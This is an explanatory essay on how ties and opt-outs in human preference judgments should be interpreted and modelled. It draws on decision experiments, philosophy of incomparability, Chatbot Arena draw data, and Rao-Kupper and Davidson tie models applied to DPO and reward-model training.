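Developers who count an opt-out as half a win for each output assume that the rater found the two about equal. Economists often make the same assumption because it lets them describe a person's preferences with one number per option. If the assumption is right, undecided people should split evenly when they have to choose.

### Flipping a coin for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this with a moral question. They told participants that two patients needed a kidney but only one was available. The patient who missed out would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. Participants saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption. One group of 62 could name a patient or choose "flip a coin", while the other 60 participants had to name a patient. Both groups answered the same 15 questions.

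The researchers called the more popular patient in each pair the majority patient. The people who could flip a coin did so 275 out of 930 times (30%).

| Format and treatment of coin flips | Majority votes | Minority votes | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin flip allowed, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% |

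Splitting the coin flips evenly gives a lower share than forced choice does, and dropping them gives a higher one. If undecided people chose at random when forced to choose, an even split would give about the same share. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both treatments at p < 0.01, but their test counted each person's 15 answers as independent, which overstates the evidence.

The published counts also allow a rough inference about what the coin-flippers would have done under forced choice. When people could flip, 62.5% of all answers named the majority patient and 29.6% were flips. If the two groups are comparable, the people who would have flipped must account for the rise from 62.5% to 83.4%:

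(83.4 − 62.5) / 29.6 ≈ 0.71

People who would have declined to choose seem to pick the majority patient about 71% of the time when they have to choose. This figure is an inference, because nobody answered in both formats.

The same calculation for single questions gives estimates from 31% to 97%, but most rest on few coin flips. The clearest case is the question that people declined most often. Of the 62 people who could flip a coin, 35 did so, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. Under forced choice, 54 out of 60 chose the more popular patient, so nearly everyone who would have flipped must have chosen that patient too. A Bradley-Terry model would give a margin of 2.2 if fitted to the forced answers, but about 0.6 if the coin flips were split evenly between the two patients.

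People may decline to choose because they consider the difference between two options too small to act on. McElfresh and colleagues describe a choice between two kidney patients who are identical, except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Under forced choice, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They apparently didn't think that one drink should decide who lives. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would still estimate a large difference between the patients, because the choices were nearly unanimous. Something similar could happen when two chatbot answers differ only in a slightly awkward phrase.

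The same patient led in both groups on all 15 questions, so the format changed only the size of the majority. A coin flip is also not quite the same as "can't tell", because it gives both patients an even chance, which some people may consider fairer than choosing one themselves. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied people who randomised between gambles and concluded that some could not compare the gambles, while others liked randomising. Few people would consider fairness when choosing between two explanations of why the sky is blue, so the 71% figure shouldn't be applied to AI outputs.

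### Five models of indecision

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out why each person declined to choose. They gave everyone 40 pairs of randomly generated patients. Of the 132 people who were allowed to flip a coin and passed the attention checks, 26 never flipped one, which left 106.

The researchers assumed that a person gives each patient a value u, a weighted sum of the three features, and has a personal threshold λ. Each possible answer ("A", "B" or "flip a coin") gets a score, and its probability is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The five models differ only in the scores:

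| Reason for flipping a coin | Score for choosing A | Score for flipping |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | uA − uB | λ |
| The patients are too different | uA − uB | 2 × (size of the gap) − λ |
| Neither is a good candidate | uA | λ |
| Both are good candidates | uA | 2 × (the lower value) − λ |
| Neither is ahead on every feature | A's smallest lead on any feature | λ |

The "too similar" model is based on the usual assumption that declining means "about equal". Suppose λ is 0.5. If the patients have the same value, the three scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, and the person flips a coin 45% of the time. If their values differ by 1, she flips 35% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 8%. In the "too different" model, she flips more often as the gap grows. McElfresh and colleagues found this counterintuitive but included it for completeness.

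They searched for the weights and threshold that made 20 of each person's answers most probable, then used the result to predict the other 20. They also tried a standard choice model, a small neural network and random guessing. The last column below converts their median log-likelihoods into the probability that a model typically gave to a person's actual answer.

| Model | People it predicted best | Typical probability of the actual answer |
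|---|---|---|
| Too similar | 29 | 43% |
| Too different | 11 | 41% |
| Neither good | 8 | 41% |
| Both good | 22 | 44% |
| Not ahead on every feature | 0 | 39% |
| Standard choice model | 5 | 41% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% |
| Random guessing | 1 | 33% |

The "too similar" model did best for only 27% of people, though this was more than for any other explanation. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people decline for different reasons. That is likely, but the figures don't firmly establish any one person's reason. The five models typically gave the actual answer a probability between 39% and 44%, and with only 20 answers to predict, luck must have decided which model did best in many of the close cases. The neural network did best for 30 people but slightly worse than guessing for the typical person, probably because it memorised its 20 training answers.

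The strong result for "both good" is easier to understand when the choice is about whom to save, because a person may want to save two young parents and refuse to choose between them. Raters comparing two excellent answers to a homework question have less reason to refuse.

The rule that one patient must be ahead on every feature may have failed because it is too demanding. One patient is younger, drinks less and has more dependants than the other in only about 13% of pairs of randomly drawn patients. A person who followed the rule strictly would flip a coin for the rest. The threshold can relax the rule, but apparently not in a way that matched what people did.

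McElfresh and colleagues also applied the models to forced choices. They assumed that someone who would like to flip a coin either thinks again until she settles on a patient or picks one at random. The two models based on the gap between patients typically gave the actual choice a probability of 63%, compared with 58% for the standard model. The researchers take this as a sign that hidden indecision affects forced choices. However, each score in these two models is one patient's value minus the other's, which doubles the gap between the scores for A and B, much as the maxdiff formula does. Since the researchers also capped the size of the weights, the two models may have predicted better partly because they could produce probabilities further from 50%.

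### Trade-offs, stakes and habits

Psychologists had proposed several of these reasons long before. Tversky and Shafir (1992) reported in *Choice under Conflict* that people sometimes put off a decision after options are added or improved. Under classical decision theory, this should never happen, because a person gives each option a value and chooses the one with the highest. Tversky and Shafir attributed the delay to conflict between options. If one flat is cheaper and the other is closer to work, choosing either means giving something up.

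The idea that trade-offs lead people to put off a choice was influential, but it has held up poorly. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total, and the results cast doubt on the link. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an undecided rater is torn between, say, friendliness and precision.

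Dhar (1997) found that people were more likely to put off choosing when the options were about equally attractive, and suggested that they hesitate because a small advantage might reverse on further thought. The effect shrank considerably after people had practised trading the options off against money. Practice or clearer criteria might therefore reduce a rater's opt-outs even if the outputs stay the same. Christiano and colleagues probably reduced opt-outs this way by telling contractors who compared robots what to look at when distances were equal.

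People also decline because a decision matters. In the seven experiments of *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. The only exception was when one option was clearly better. A rater may therefore opt out more often when comparing two medical answers than when comparing two limericks, even if the medical answers are no closer in quality than the limericks.

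Some people decline to choose more often than others. In a small experiment by Su (2023), 28 participants put off fewer than about 20% of their choices and 17 put off more. Low overall value of the options predicted these delays better than similarity between them did. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) distinguishes three causes of putting off a choice: unattractive options, indecision and too many options. The third is more relevant to ranking nine outputs than to comparing two.

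Forcing undecided people to choose may favour bland options. Dhar and Simonson's 2003 study of forced choice included an "all-average" option, which *Context Effects without Context Attribute Balance as a Reason for Choice* (2005) describes as average by a standard largely independent of the alternatives. When shoppers could choose nothing, the all-average option lost share relative to the others, evidently because people who could not decide had been choosing it. This literature contains no such experiment on AI outputs, but if undecided raters click on the inoffensive answer, a reward model will learn to treat inoffensiveness as what people want.

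### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers have also asked whether there are pairs in which even a perfect judge would find neither option better. Joseph Raz imagined a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because a slightly better legal career still wouldn't be clearly better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) discusses this reasoning as the *small-improvement argument*.

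One reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. John Broome argued for this by comparing one fixed career with a series of ever better versions of the other, in the middle of which neither career is clearly better. His argument depends on the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Other philosophers have offered many counterexamples to this principle. Defenders of vagueness can also appeal to simplicity, since everyone already accepts that some evaluative words are vague.

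Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Yet she argues that they are comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small step along this line could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. A critic can answer that her argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

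McElfresh and colleagues cite Chang's paper in support of their "too similar" model. The citation is misleading because parity arises between things that differ greatly, not between things too similar to tell apart.

A developer could try the small-improvement test on a rater who can't choose between outputs A and B by correcting a flaw in A and asking again. If she still can't choose, the outputs may be incomparable, or the difference between them may be too small for her to notice. Suppose she notices only differences of 1 unit or more, and A is worth 0 and B 0.9. An improved A worth 1.2 is noticeably better than the original but only 0.3 better than B, so she still can't choose. To rule out this explanation, the improvement must exceed 2 units, so that A goes from at most 1 unit below B to more than 1 unit above it. This works only if she compares two very different outputs as precisely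 as two versions of the same one, which is doubtful.

### Separating "the same" from "I don't know"

Economists call a person's preferences *incomplete* if the person can't rank some pairs of options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) looked for such pairs by offering 501 people "exactly the same" and "I don't know" as separate answers. Participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was.

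Paying people for honest answers was difficult because giving an undecided person one of the two gambles makes the choice for her. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would estimate their preferences from their answers, ignoring every "I don't know", and use the estimates to pick a gamble they hadn't seen. Unlike Shah and Zhou's payment rule for honest skipping, this method needs no answer key. Participants could in principle manipulate it, as Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge, but few seem to have tried.

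People gave the two answers for different pairs of gambles. They compared each gamble with one of two reference gambles. The distances below are in dollars, with a gamble's two payoffs as its coordinates.

| Reference gamble (not a verb / verb) | Answered "the same" | Average distance | Answered "I don't know" | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 / $11 | 4.7% | 2.6 | 2.2% | 6.4 |
| $14 / $2 | 4.6% | 3.3 | 3.3% | 9.6 |

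People said "the same" about gambles with similar payoffs and "I don't know" about gambles with very different ones. This suggests that raters find unlike things harder to compare. It doesn't show that one gamble was much better, because two gambles with very different payoffs can be about equally attractive. If a single opt-out button had recorded both answers, a developer who read every click as "equal" would have been wrong about 37% of them.

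Even with separate buttons for "the same" and "don't know", a tie can also express ignorance. In another version of their experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When each gamble paid $14 in one case and a different unknown amount in the other, 51% of people said the gambles were the same and 36% said they didn't know. Calling them the same is defensible, since people had no reason to favour either.

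Better information may not help undecided people much. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 39% in the original experiment. Most of the difficulty apparently came from people's attitudes to risk, not their beliefs about verbs. Similarly, more information might not help a rater who can't decide between a cautious answer and a bold one, though it would help one who doesn't know the safe dose of a drug.

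The same 501 people also compared every pair under forced choice, either before or after the four-answer version. In 15% of the cases where they freely stated a preference, they chose the other gamble under forced choice. These reversals were most common on the pairs that other people marked "I don't know", so opt-outs captured only part of the uncertainty. Forced choice also produced more circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which affected 4.1% of forced choices, compared with 1.9% of freely stated preferences, or 3.6% if circles involving ties are included.

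When people were forced to choose, some of their preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of these circles to pairs that the same people marked "the same" or "I don't know" when those answers were available. Such pairs appeared in 30% of the circles but also in 23% of the consistent sets, which weakens the evidence for this explanation. Nielsen and Rigotti consider forced choice a fairly good guide in simple decisions, because people said "I don't know" in only 2–3% of comparisons. That may not hold for long chatbot answers, which are harder to compare than the pairs of dollar amounts used in the study.

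Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found a similar pattern with real goods. People chose headsets from various menus, and some could pay a small fee to postpone a choice until the end of the session. According to the study's supplement, 72% of those who could postpone never chose one headset over another on one menu and then did the reverse on a different menu, compared with 56% of those who had to choose. Some gap is to be expected, because people who postpone make fewer choices that could conflict. The gap also seemed to narrow during the session, perhaps because having to choose made people work out what they liked. This is an argument for forcing raters to choose, at least after a warm-up.

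Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, distinguished indifference from indecision by what people did rather than what they said. People could select several options, which indicated that they liked them equally, or avoid choosing at a small expected cost, which indicated indecision. Ordinary preferences best explained the choices of 33% of people over 50 decisions each, and incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. No model fitted the remaining 45% well. Developers could similarly let raters select both outputs, although charging them for declining would need care in a workplace.

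### What a draw between chatbots means

Rating systems on sites such as Chatbot Arena commonly treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three sets of comparisons. The largest had 106,000 comparisons between 55 text models, and the other two covered search and images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each set.

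For each battle in order, the researchers predicted a win, loss or draw from the two models' current ratings, then updated the ratings. They repeated this without updating after draws, but still tried to predict them. Accuracy rose by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, which is a small change. With Bradley-Terry ratings on the search battles, for instance, it went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the gain came from ignoring draws.

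The chance of a draw was almost the same however far apart the two models' ratings were, except in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps, where it was 4% to 11% lower. The difference should be larger if draws meant that the two models were equally good.

The prompt mattered more. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of battles usually end in a draw, about 48% would do so on prompts rated 0 for difficulty. When a prompt asks for the capital of France, both models can answer correctly, so the visitor has no reason to prefer either answer. Visitors were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective prompts.

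These results undermine the idea that a draw means the two models are equally good, but it could still mean that the two outputs are. Two correct answers to an easy question are about equally good, even if one model is far better at hard questions. Many of these draws may therefore be fairly read as "about equal" when training a reward model, which scores outputs, but they provide little information about how models should score on a leaderboard.

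Harder prompts did not lead to noticeably more draws, which is surprising if visitors opt out when they lack the knowledge to judge. But GPT-4.1 rated how hard each prompt was to answer, and some hard questions have answers that are easy to check. Nobody in the study compared its ratings with human ones. Visitors also choose their own prompts, so they may avoid topics they couldn't judge. Tang and colleagues don't explain how they counted "both are bad" votes. If easy prompts attract ties and hard ones attract "both are bad" votes, counting both as draws would hide the difference.

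## How statistical models and training losses handle ties

A developer can discard a recorded tie, count it as half a win for each output, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. The choice changes the estimated margin. Suppose 100 raters compare outputs A and B, and 60 choose A, 20 choose B and 20 answer "tie".

### Discarding ties and counting half-wins

If the developer discards the ties, A wins 60 of the remaining 80 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry margin is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which here is log(60/20) = 1.10.

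The margin does not reflect how many raters saw no difference. If 6 raters had chosen A, 2 had chosen B and 92 had answered "tie", the margin would still be 1.10.

Half-wins keep that information. In the original example, A has 60 + 10 = 70 wins and B has 30, so the margin is log(70/30) = 0.85. With 92 ties, it would be log(52/48) = 0.08. Christiano and colleagues treated ties this way, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same rule in Chatbot Arena's ranking method.

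Counting a tie as half a win for each output gives, on average, the same result as a forced choice in which undecided raters toss a coin, although the kidney experiment suggests that real people may lean one way. Under either treatment, the Bradley-Terry model cannot predict how often future comparisons will end in a tie, because it has only two outcomes.

### The Rao-Kupper model

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that people can't perceive very small differences. As in Thurstone's account, the rater perceives the true margin m plus a random error. She chooses A if the perceived difference is above a threshold α, B if it is below −α, and "tie" if it is in between.

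If the errors are the ones that lead to Bradley-Terry, the chance that A clears the threshold is the usual formula with m − α in place of m:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − α)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(m + α))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Statisticians often write the model in terms of *strengths*, the exponentials of the scores. With a = exp(rA), b = exp(rB) and ν = exp(α), the same three probabilities are

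P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (νa + b)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(νa + b))

If the threshold is zero, ν is 1, ties disappear and the model becomes Bradley-Terry.

In the example, the margin m and threshold α can be calculated from the log-odds of each output winning, counting ties as not winning. For A this is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which must equal m − α. For B it is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, which must equal −m − α. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2m = 1.79, so the margin is 0.90. Adding them gives −2α = −0.98, so the threshold is 0.49.

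The result is below 1.10 because a threshold turns a larger share of the weaker output's wins into ties. With a margin of 0.90 and no threshold, A would win 71 comparisons and B would win 29. The threshold turns 11 of A's wins and 9 of B's into ties, so A loses 15% of its wins and B loses 31%. The remaining score of 60 to 20 therefore exaggerates A's lead. Counting each tie as half a win for each output slightly understates the lead, because it splits the 20 ties evenly.

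### The Davidson model

Davidson's 1970 model follows from two requirements. The first, a principle from the psychologist Duncan Luce, is that the ratio of A's wins to B's should equal the ratio of their strengths, a/b. Rao and Kupper's model does not meet this requirement. In the example, A wins three times as often as B, but the fitted strengths differ by a factor of only exp(0.90), or about 2.4.

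The second requirement is that the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. This makes ties most likely when the outputs are close. The geometric mean is 40% if each output has a 40% chance of winning, but 26% if the chances are 70% and 10%.

The formulas follow directly. The first requirement means that the chances of winning are ca and cb for some number c. The second makes the chance of a tie cδ√(ab), where δ sets how common ties are. The three must add up to 1, so c = 1 / (a + b + δ√(ab)) and

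P(A wins) = a / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(tie) = δ√(ab) / (a + b + δ√(ab))

In the example, A wins three times as often as B, so a/b = 3 and the margin is log 3 = 1.10, the same as if the developer had discarded the ties. The number of ties affects only δ, which is 20/√(60 × 20) = 0.58. More generally, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains that when a comparison has a winner, the Davidson model gives the same probabilities as Bradley-Terry.

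The last column below shows how many of the 20 ties a developer would have to give to each output to get the same margin from Bradley-Terry.

| Treatment | Estimated margin | Equivalent split of the ties (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 1.10 | 15–5 |
| Half-wins | 0.85 | 10–10 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.90 | 11–9 |
| Davidson, one pair | 1.10 | 15–5 |

With 100 judgements, the choice of tie treatment affects the margin about as much as chance. The standard error of the first margin is 0.26, and the largest gap between treatments is 0.25. With 10,000 judgements, the standard error would fall to 0.026, but the gap would stay the same.

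### Sharing a tie parameter between pairs

The Davidson model matches discarding ties only because a single pair has its own δ, which can fit any number of ties. Developers usually fit one δ to many pairs. The fitted model must then reproduce each output's wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties across all pairs, but it need not reproduce the number in each pair.

Suppose another 100 raters compare outputs X and Y, with 10 choosing X, 10 choosing Y and 80 answering "tie". Fitting both pairs with the same δ raises A's margin over B from 1.10 to 1.86. The fitted δ implies that ties are very common between equal outputs, so having only 20 ties between A and B suggests that they are far apart. If X and Y had split 50 to 50 without any ties, A's margin would fall from 1.10 to 0.95, because 20 ties would then suggest that A and B are close. As more tie-free pairs were added, the margin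 would approach 0.85, the half-win result.

This reasoning works only if raters are equally ready to answer "tie" on every pair. If X and Y are two correct answers to an easy question, we can learn little from their 80 ties about how to interpret the 20 between A and B.

If every competitor in a tournament meets every other equally often, the Davidson model ranks them in the same order for any value of δ. This is the order of a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. Treating each tie as half a win therefore gives the same order, although the margins may differ. Public chatbot rankings don't have such a balanced schedule, so the two methods could produce different orders.

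Firth and colleagues also extend the model to larger sets. When a rater picks the best of three outputs, there are seven possible results: three with a single winner, three with two joint winners and one three-way tie. The chance of each result is proportional to the geometric mean of the winners' strengths, multiplied by one parameter for two-way ties or another for three-way ties. A rater who likes two of the three outputs equally could then select both, and a developer could still use her judgment in a ranking.

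### Ties between chatbots

Ameli and colleagues tested these models on about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons between 129 chatbots, 20.4% of which were ties. With one tie parameter for all pairs, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both had errors of more than 10% on the ties.

A separate parameter for each of the 3,455 chatbot pairs would fit better but could easily overfit. The researchers instead made each pair's parameter the sum of one contribution from each chatbot. This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and also improved the fit to wins and losses.

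Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because the version used for the main ranking has 20 tie-related numbers per chatbot, or 2,580 in total, which is not many fewer than one per pair. The single parameter's failure is more informative, because one parameter should have come closer to predicting ties if closeness in score explained them.

How a statistical model handled ties affected the chatbot rankings less than whether it allowed for correlations between chatbots' performances. The top chatbots kept similar positions under all the models that the researchers compared, while those lower down moved more. A developer who only wants to know which chatbot is best may therefore not need a complicated tie model, but one who wants to predict how often users will see no difference does need one.

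### Putting ties into DPO

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula. The loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the recorded answer, which can now be a tie. Everything else in DPO can stay the same, because both formulas depend only on the reward margin.

The researchers set the tie parameters so that equally good outputs would tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and δ = 2 in the Davidson model as written above. The table shows how strongly one record then pushes the margin up (+) or down (−) during training, leaving out DPO's constant β. It also includes the half-win treatment.

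| Current margin | Win, ordinary DPO | Win, Rao-Kupper | Win, Davidson | Tie, half-wins | Tie, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.73 | +0.89 | +0.62 | +0.23 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | +0.52 | +0.38 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

A win always pushes the margin up, while a tie pulls it towards zero. Every margin is zero at the start of DPO training, so a tie has no effect until training on other pairs moves that pair's margin. If the developer labels the same pair as a win, the win label pushes the margin up by 0.50 from the first step.

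For translation, Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a pair with a clear winner. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of all pairs were ties. For summarization, they used the Reddit data from Stiennon and colleagues, in which people had picked a winner for every pair. They trained a model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO, then relabelled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

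Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one output labelled as the winner, made both the translations and the summaries worse. The tie-aware losses avoided this harm and performed about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone. They also kept the trained model closer to its starting point, as measured by how far its probabilities had shifted. That can be useful because developers limit how far a model drifts during preference training.

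The theory behind DPO helps explain why ties have this effect. If a share γ of raters prefers the first output, the ideal trained model multiplies the original ratio of the two outputs' probabilities by

(γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β)

A tied pair has an even split, so γ is 0.5 and the ratio doesn't change. Even a slight preference can change it a great deal. With β = 0.1, one of the values the researchers used, a 60–40 split multiplies the ratio by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

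Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs developed strong preferences between outputs that were tied by construction. On new translation pairs, with β = 0.1, its margins for ties averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so many were very large in one direction or the other. With the Rao-Kupper loss and tied training pairs, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. That model correctly identified 72% of tied pairs, compared with 33% for the ordinary DPO model, but its accuracy on clear pairs was 75% instead of 87%.

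These results support labelling known ties as ties instead of inventing winners. They support keeping ties less strongly, because discarding them led to similar task performance. The translation experiments used BLEURT both to select the pairs and to score the final translations, which may have favoured the method. Half-wins also pull the margin towards zero and require no new model, but the main experiments didn't include them.

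### Reward models trained with ties

Forced choice can shrink a reward model's margins even if undecided raters choose at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate by how much. They assume that the Rao-Kupper model describes raters correctly, and that raters who would have answered "tie" pick each output half the time. If the true margin is m, a Bradley-Terry reward model will learn

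m + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)exp(−m)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−m))]

The added term always pulls the margin towards zero. In the example, m is 0.90 and ν is 1.63, so the term is −0.05 and the reward model learns the half-win margin of 0.85. The effect is much larger when ties are common. If ν is 5, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.58.

This shrinkage makes some outputs look closer than they are and, unlike sampling error, doesn't disappear with more data. It doesn't change which output has the higher reward, but it matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward as well as the order.

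Liu and colleagues had no preference data in which people had marked ties, so they used two AI models to judge whether pairs of chatbot replies were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. This fourfold difference suggests that the tie labels depended heavily on which model assigned them.

The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a tie-aware Rao-Kupper version on training sets with different shares of ties. AI judges preferred the tie-aware model's replies more often as the share of ties grew, and its advantage was clear when every training pair was a tie.

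That last case shows that false winners do harm, but not that a model learns anything useful from ties. Training starts with every margin at zero, where a tie has no effect, so a tie-aware model trained only on ties should hardly change. The comparison is therefore roughly between the starting model and a model that DPO has trained on nearly arbitrary winners.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) had a similar difficulty in *TODO*. They also put the Rao-Kupper formula into DPO, and defined a tie as two outputs that GPT-4 scored equally. The table shows average scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks for Mistral-7B, a small language model that scored 69.3 before preference training.

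| Share of ties in the training data | Ordinary DPO | Tie-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 |

The tie-aware method did better in every row, but its largest advantage came when the data had no ties. Without ties, it only subtracts a constant 0.5 from the margin of every winning pair, much as Llama 2's loss does with graded pairs. Adding ties improved its best score by less than 0.2 points. Ordinary DPO also did better with 10% or 20% ties than with none. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results and suggests that these benchmark scores vary for reasons other than ties.

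Guo and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, using human votes from Chatbot Arena. When ties made up 17% of the training data, ordinary DPO predicted 76.3% of human preferences and the tie-aware version predicted 78.5%. Without ties, ordinary DPO did better, at 77.5% against 76.8%. One would expect this pattern if the tie-aware loss made better use of the ties. But the differences are small. The test set the researchers built from GPT-4's scores had 1,500 pairs, and on a set of that size a two-point gap could be due to chance.

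### Ties marked by paid raters

Work on AI-generated video has since produced larger collections of ties recorded by human raters. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos made from the same prompts. The annotators chose A, B or "ties" for each pair on three separate criteria: visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt.

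Ties seem to have been very common in the study's benchmark. A scorer that assigned random numbers matched 59% of the labels for motion quality, because the researchers set each scorer's cut-off for calling a pair a tie to maximize its accuracy. The simplest way for a random scorer to reach 59% is to call nearly every pair a tie, so ties probably made up close to that share of the labels. For matching the prompt, the random scorer matched 37% of the labels. A single overall "tie" button would have hidden such differences between qualities.

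The team trained two reward models under the same settings, one with the Bradley-Terry loss and one with the Rao-Kupper loss. On new pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gave many ties a sizeable margin, while the Rao-Kupper model kept most ties near zero and still gave clear winners large margins. This confirms with human ties what Chen and colleagues had found with artificial ones. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a more recent project on fast video generation, also trains its reward model with the Rao-Kupper loss.

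Researchers have mostly set the tie parameter by hand instead of estimating it from raters' answers, and their settings imply very different habits:

| Use of the Rao-Kupper model | ν | Chance that equal outputs tie |
|---|---|---|
| The 60/20/20 example | 1.63 | 24% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1.65 | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | 50% |
| The two video projects | 5 | 67% |

The last column is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). When ν is below 2, a tie is never the most likely outcome, even for two identical outputs. A high ν may suit raters who use the tie button often. It also makes each tie pull less on the margin, because the model gives ties a higher probability. At a margin of 1, the pull is 0.37 when ν is 3 and 0.28 when ν is 5. A developer who has ties from human raters could estimate ν from the data, as in the worked example, or separately for each rater if some use the button much more than others.

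*SoliReward* (2025), another video study, found that some supposed ties should be left out of training. Its raters judged each video separately, for example by marking whether a person's body looked deformed. The researchers could then pair two good videos or two bad ones and treat them as tied. Adding 150,000 pairs of bad videos made the reward model less accurate, and a video generator trained with it produced less realistic people. This happened because two videos can both fail the test even though one shows a slightly bent finger and the other a person with three arms. The better-performing version still included pairs of good videos.

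Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" votes raise the same problem. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) extends the Rao-Kupper model with a separate probability for that answer. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero, so a "both are bad" vote becomes more likely when both real models have low scores for a prompt. The scores therefore give some information about absolute quality, much like an acceptability anchor in best-worst scaling.

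Researchers also use tie models on data that involves no raters. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson formulas to reasoning models whose answers are either right or wrong. Two models tie on a problem if both solve it or both fail, so the meaning of a tie is certain, which is rarely the case when a rater chooses "tie".

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask an AI judge how two texts differ and record which features it mentions, such as grammar or work experience. Their formula for the chance that the judge doesn't mention a feature has the same form as Davidson's formula for a tie, but with a separate parameter for each feature. This helps distinguish features on which the texts are similar from features the judge rarely mentions.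 If the judge seldom mentions grammar, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that two texts are equally grammatical. The study didn't involve human raters, but the same idea could apply to a person who clicks "tie" on most pairs.

### What the models assume about a tie

The evidence for tie-aware training of language models still comes mostly from artificial ties. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs testing on ties marked by people, and Liu and colleagues say the same of theirs. When a tie is defined by nearly equal BLEURT scores or a small reward margin, the two outputs are close in quality by definition, according to that measure. Such experiments can show that a tie-aware loss works when ties mean the outputs are close in quality, but they cannot show whether raters' ties mean this.

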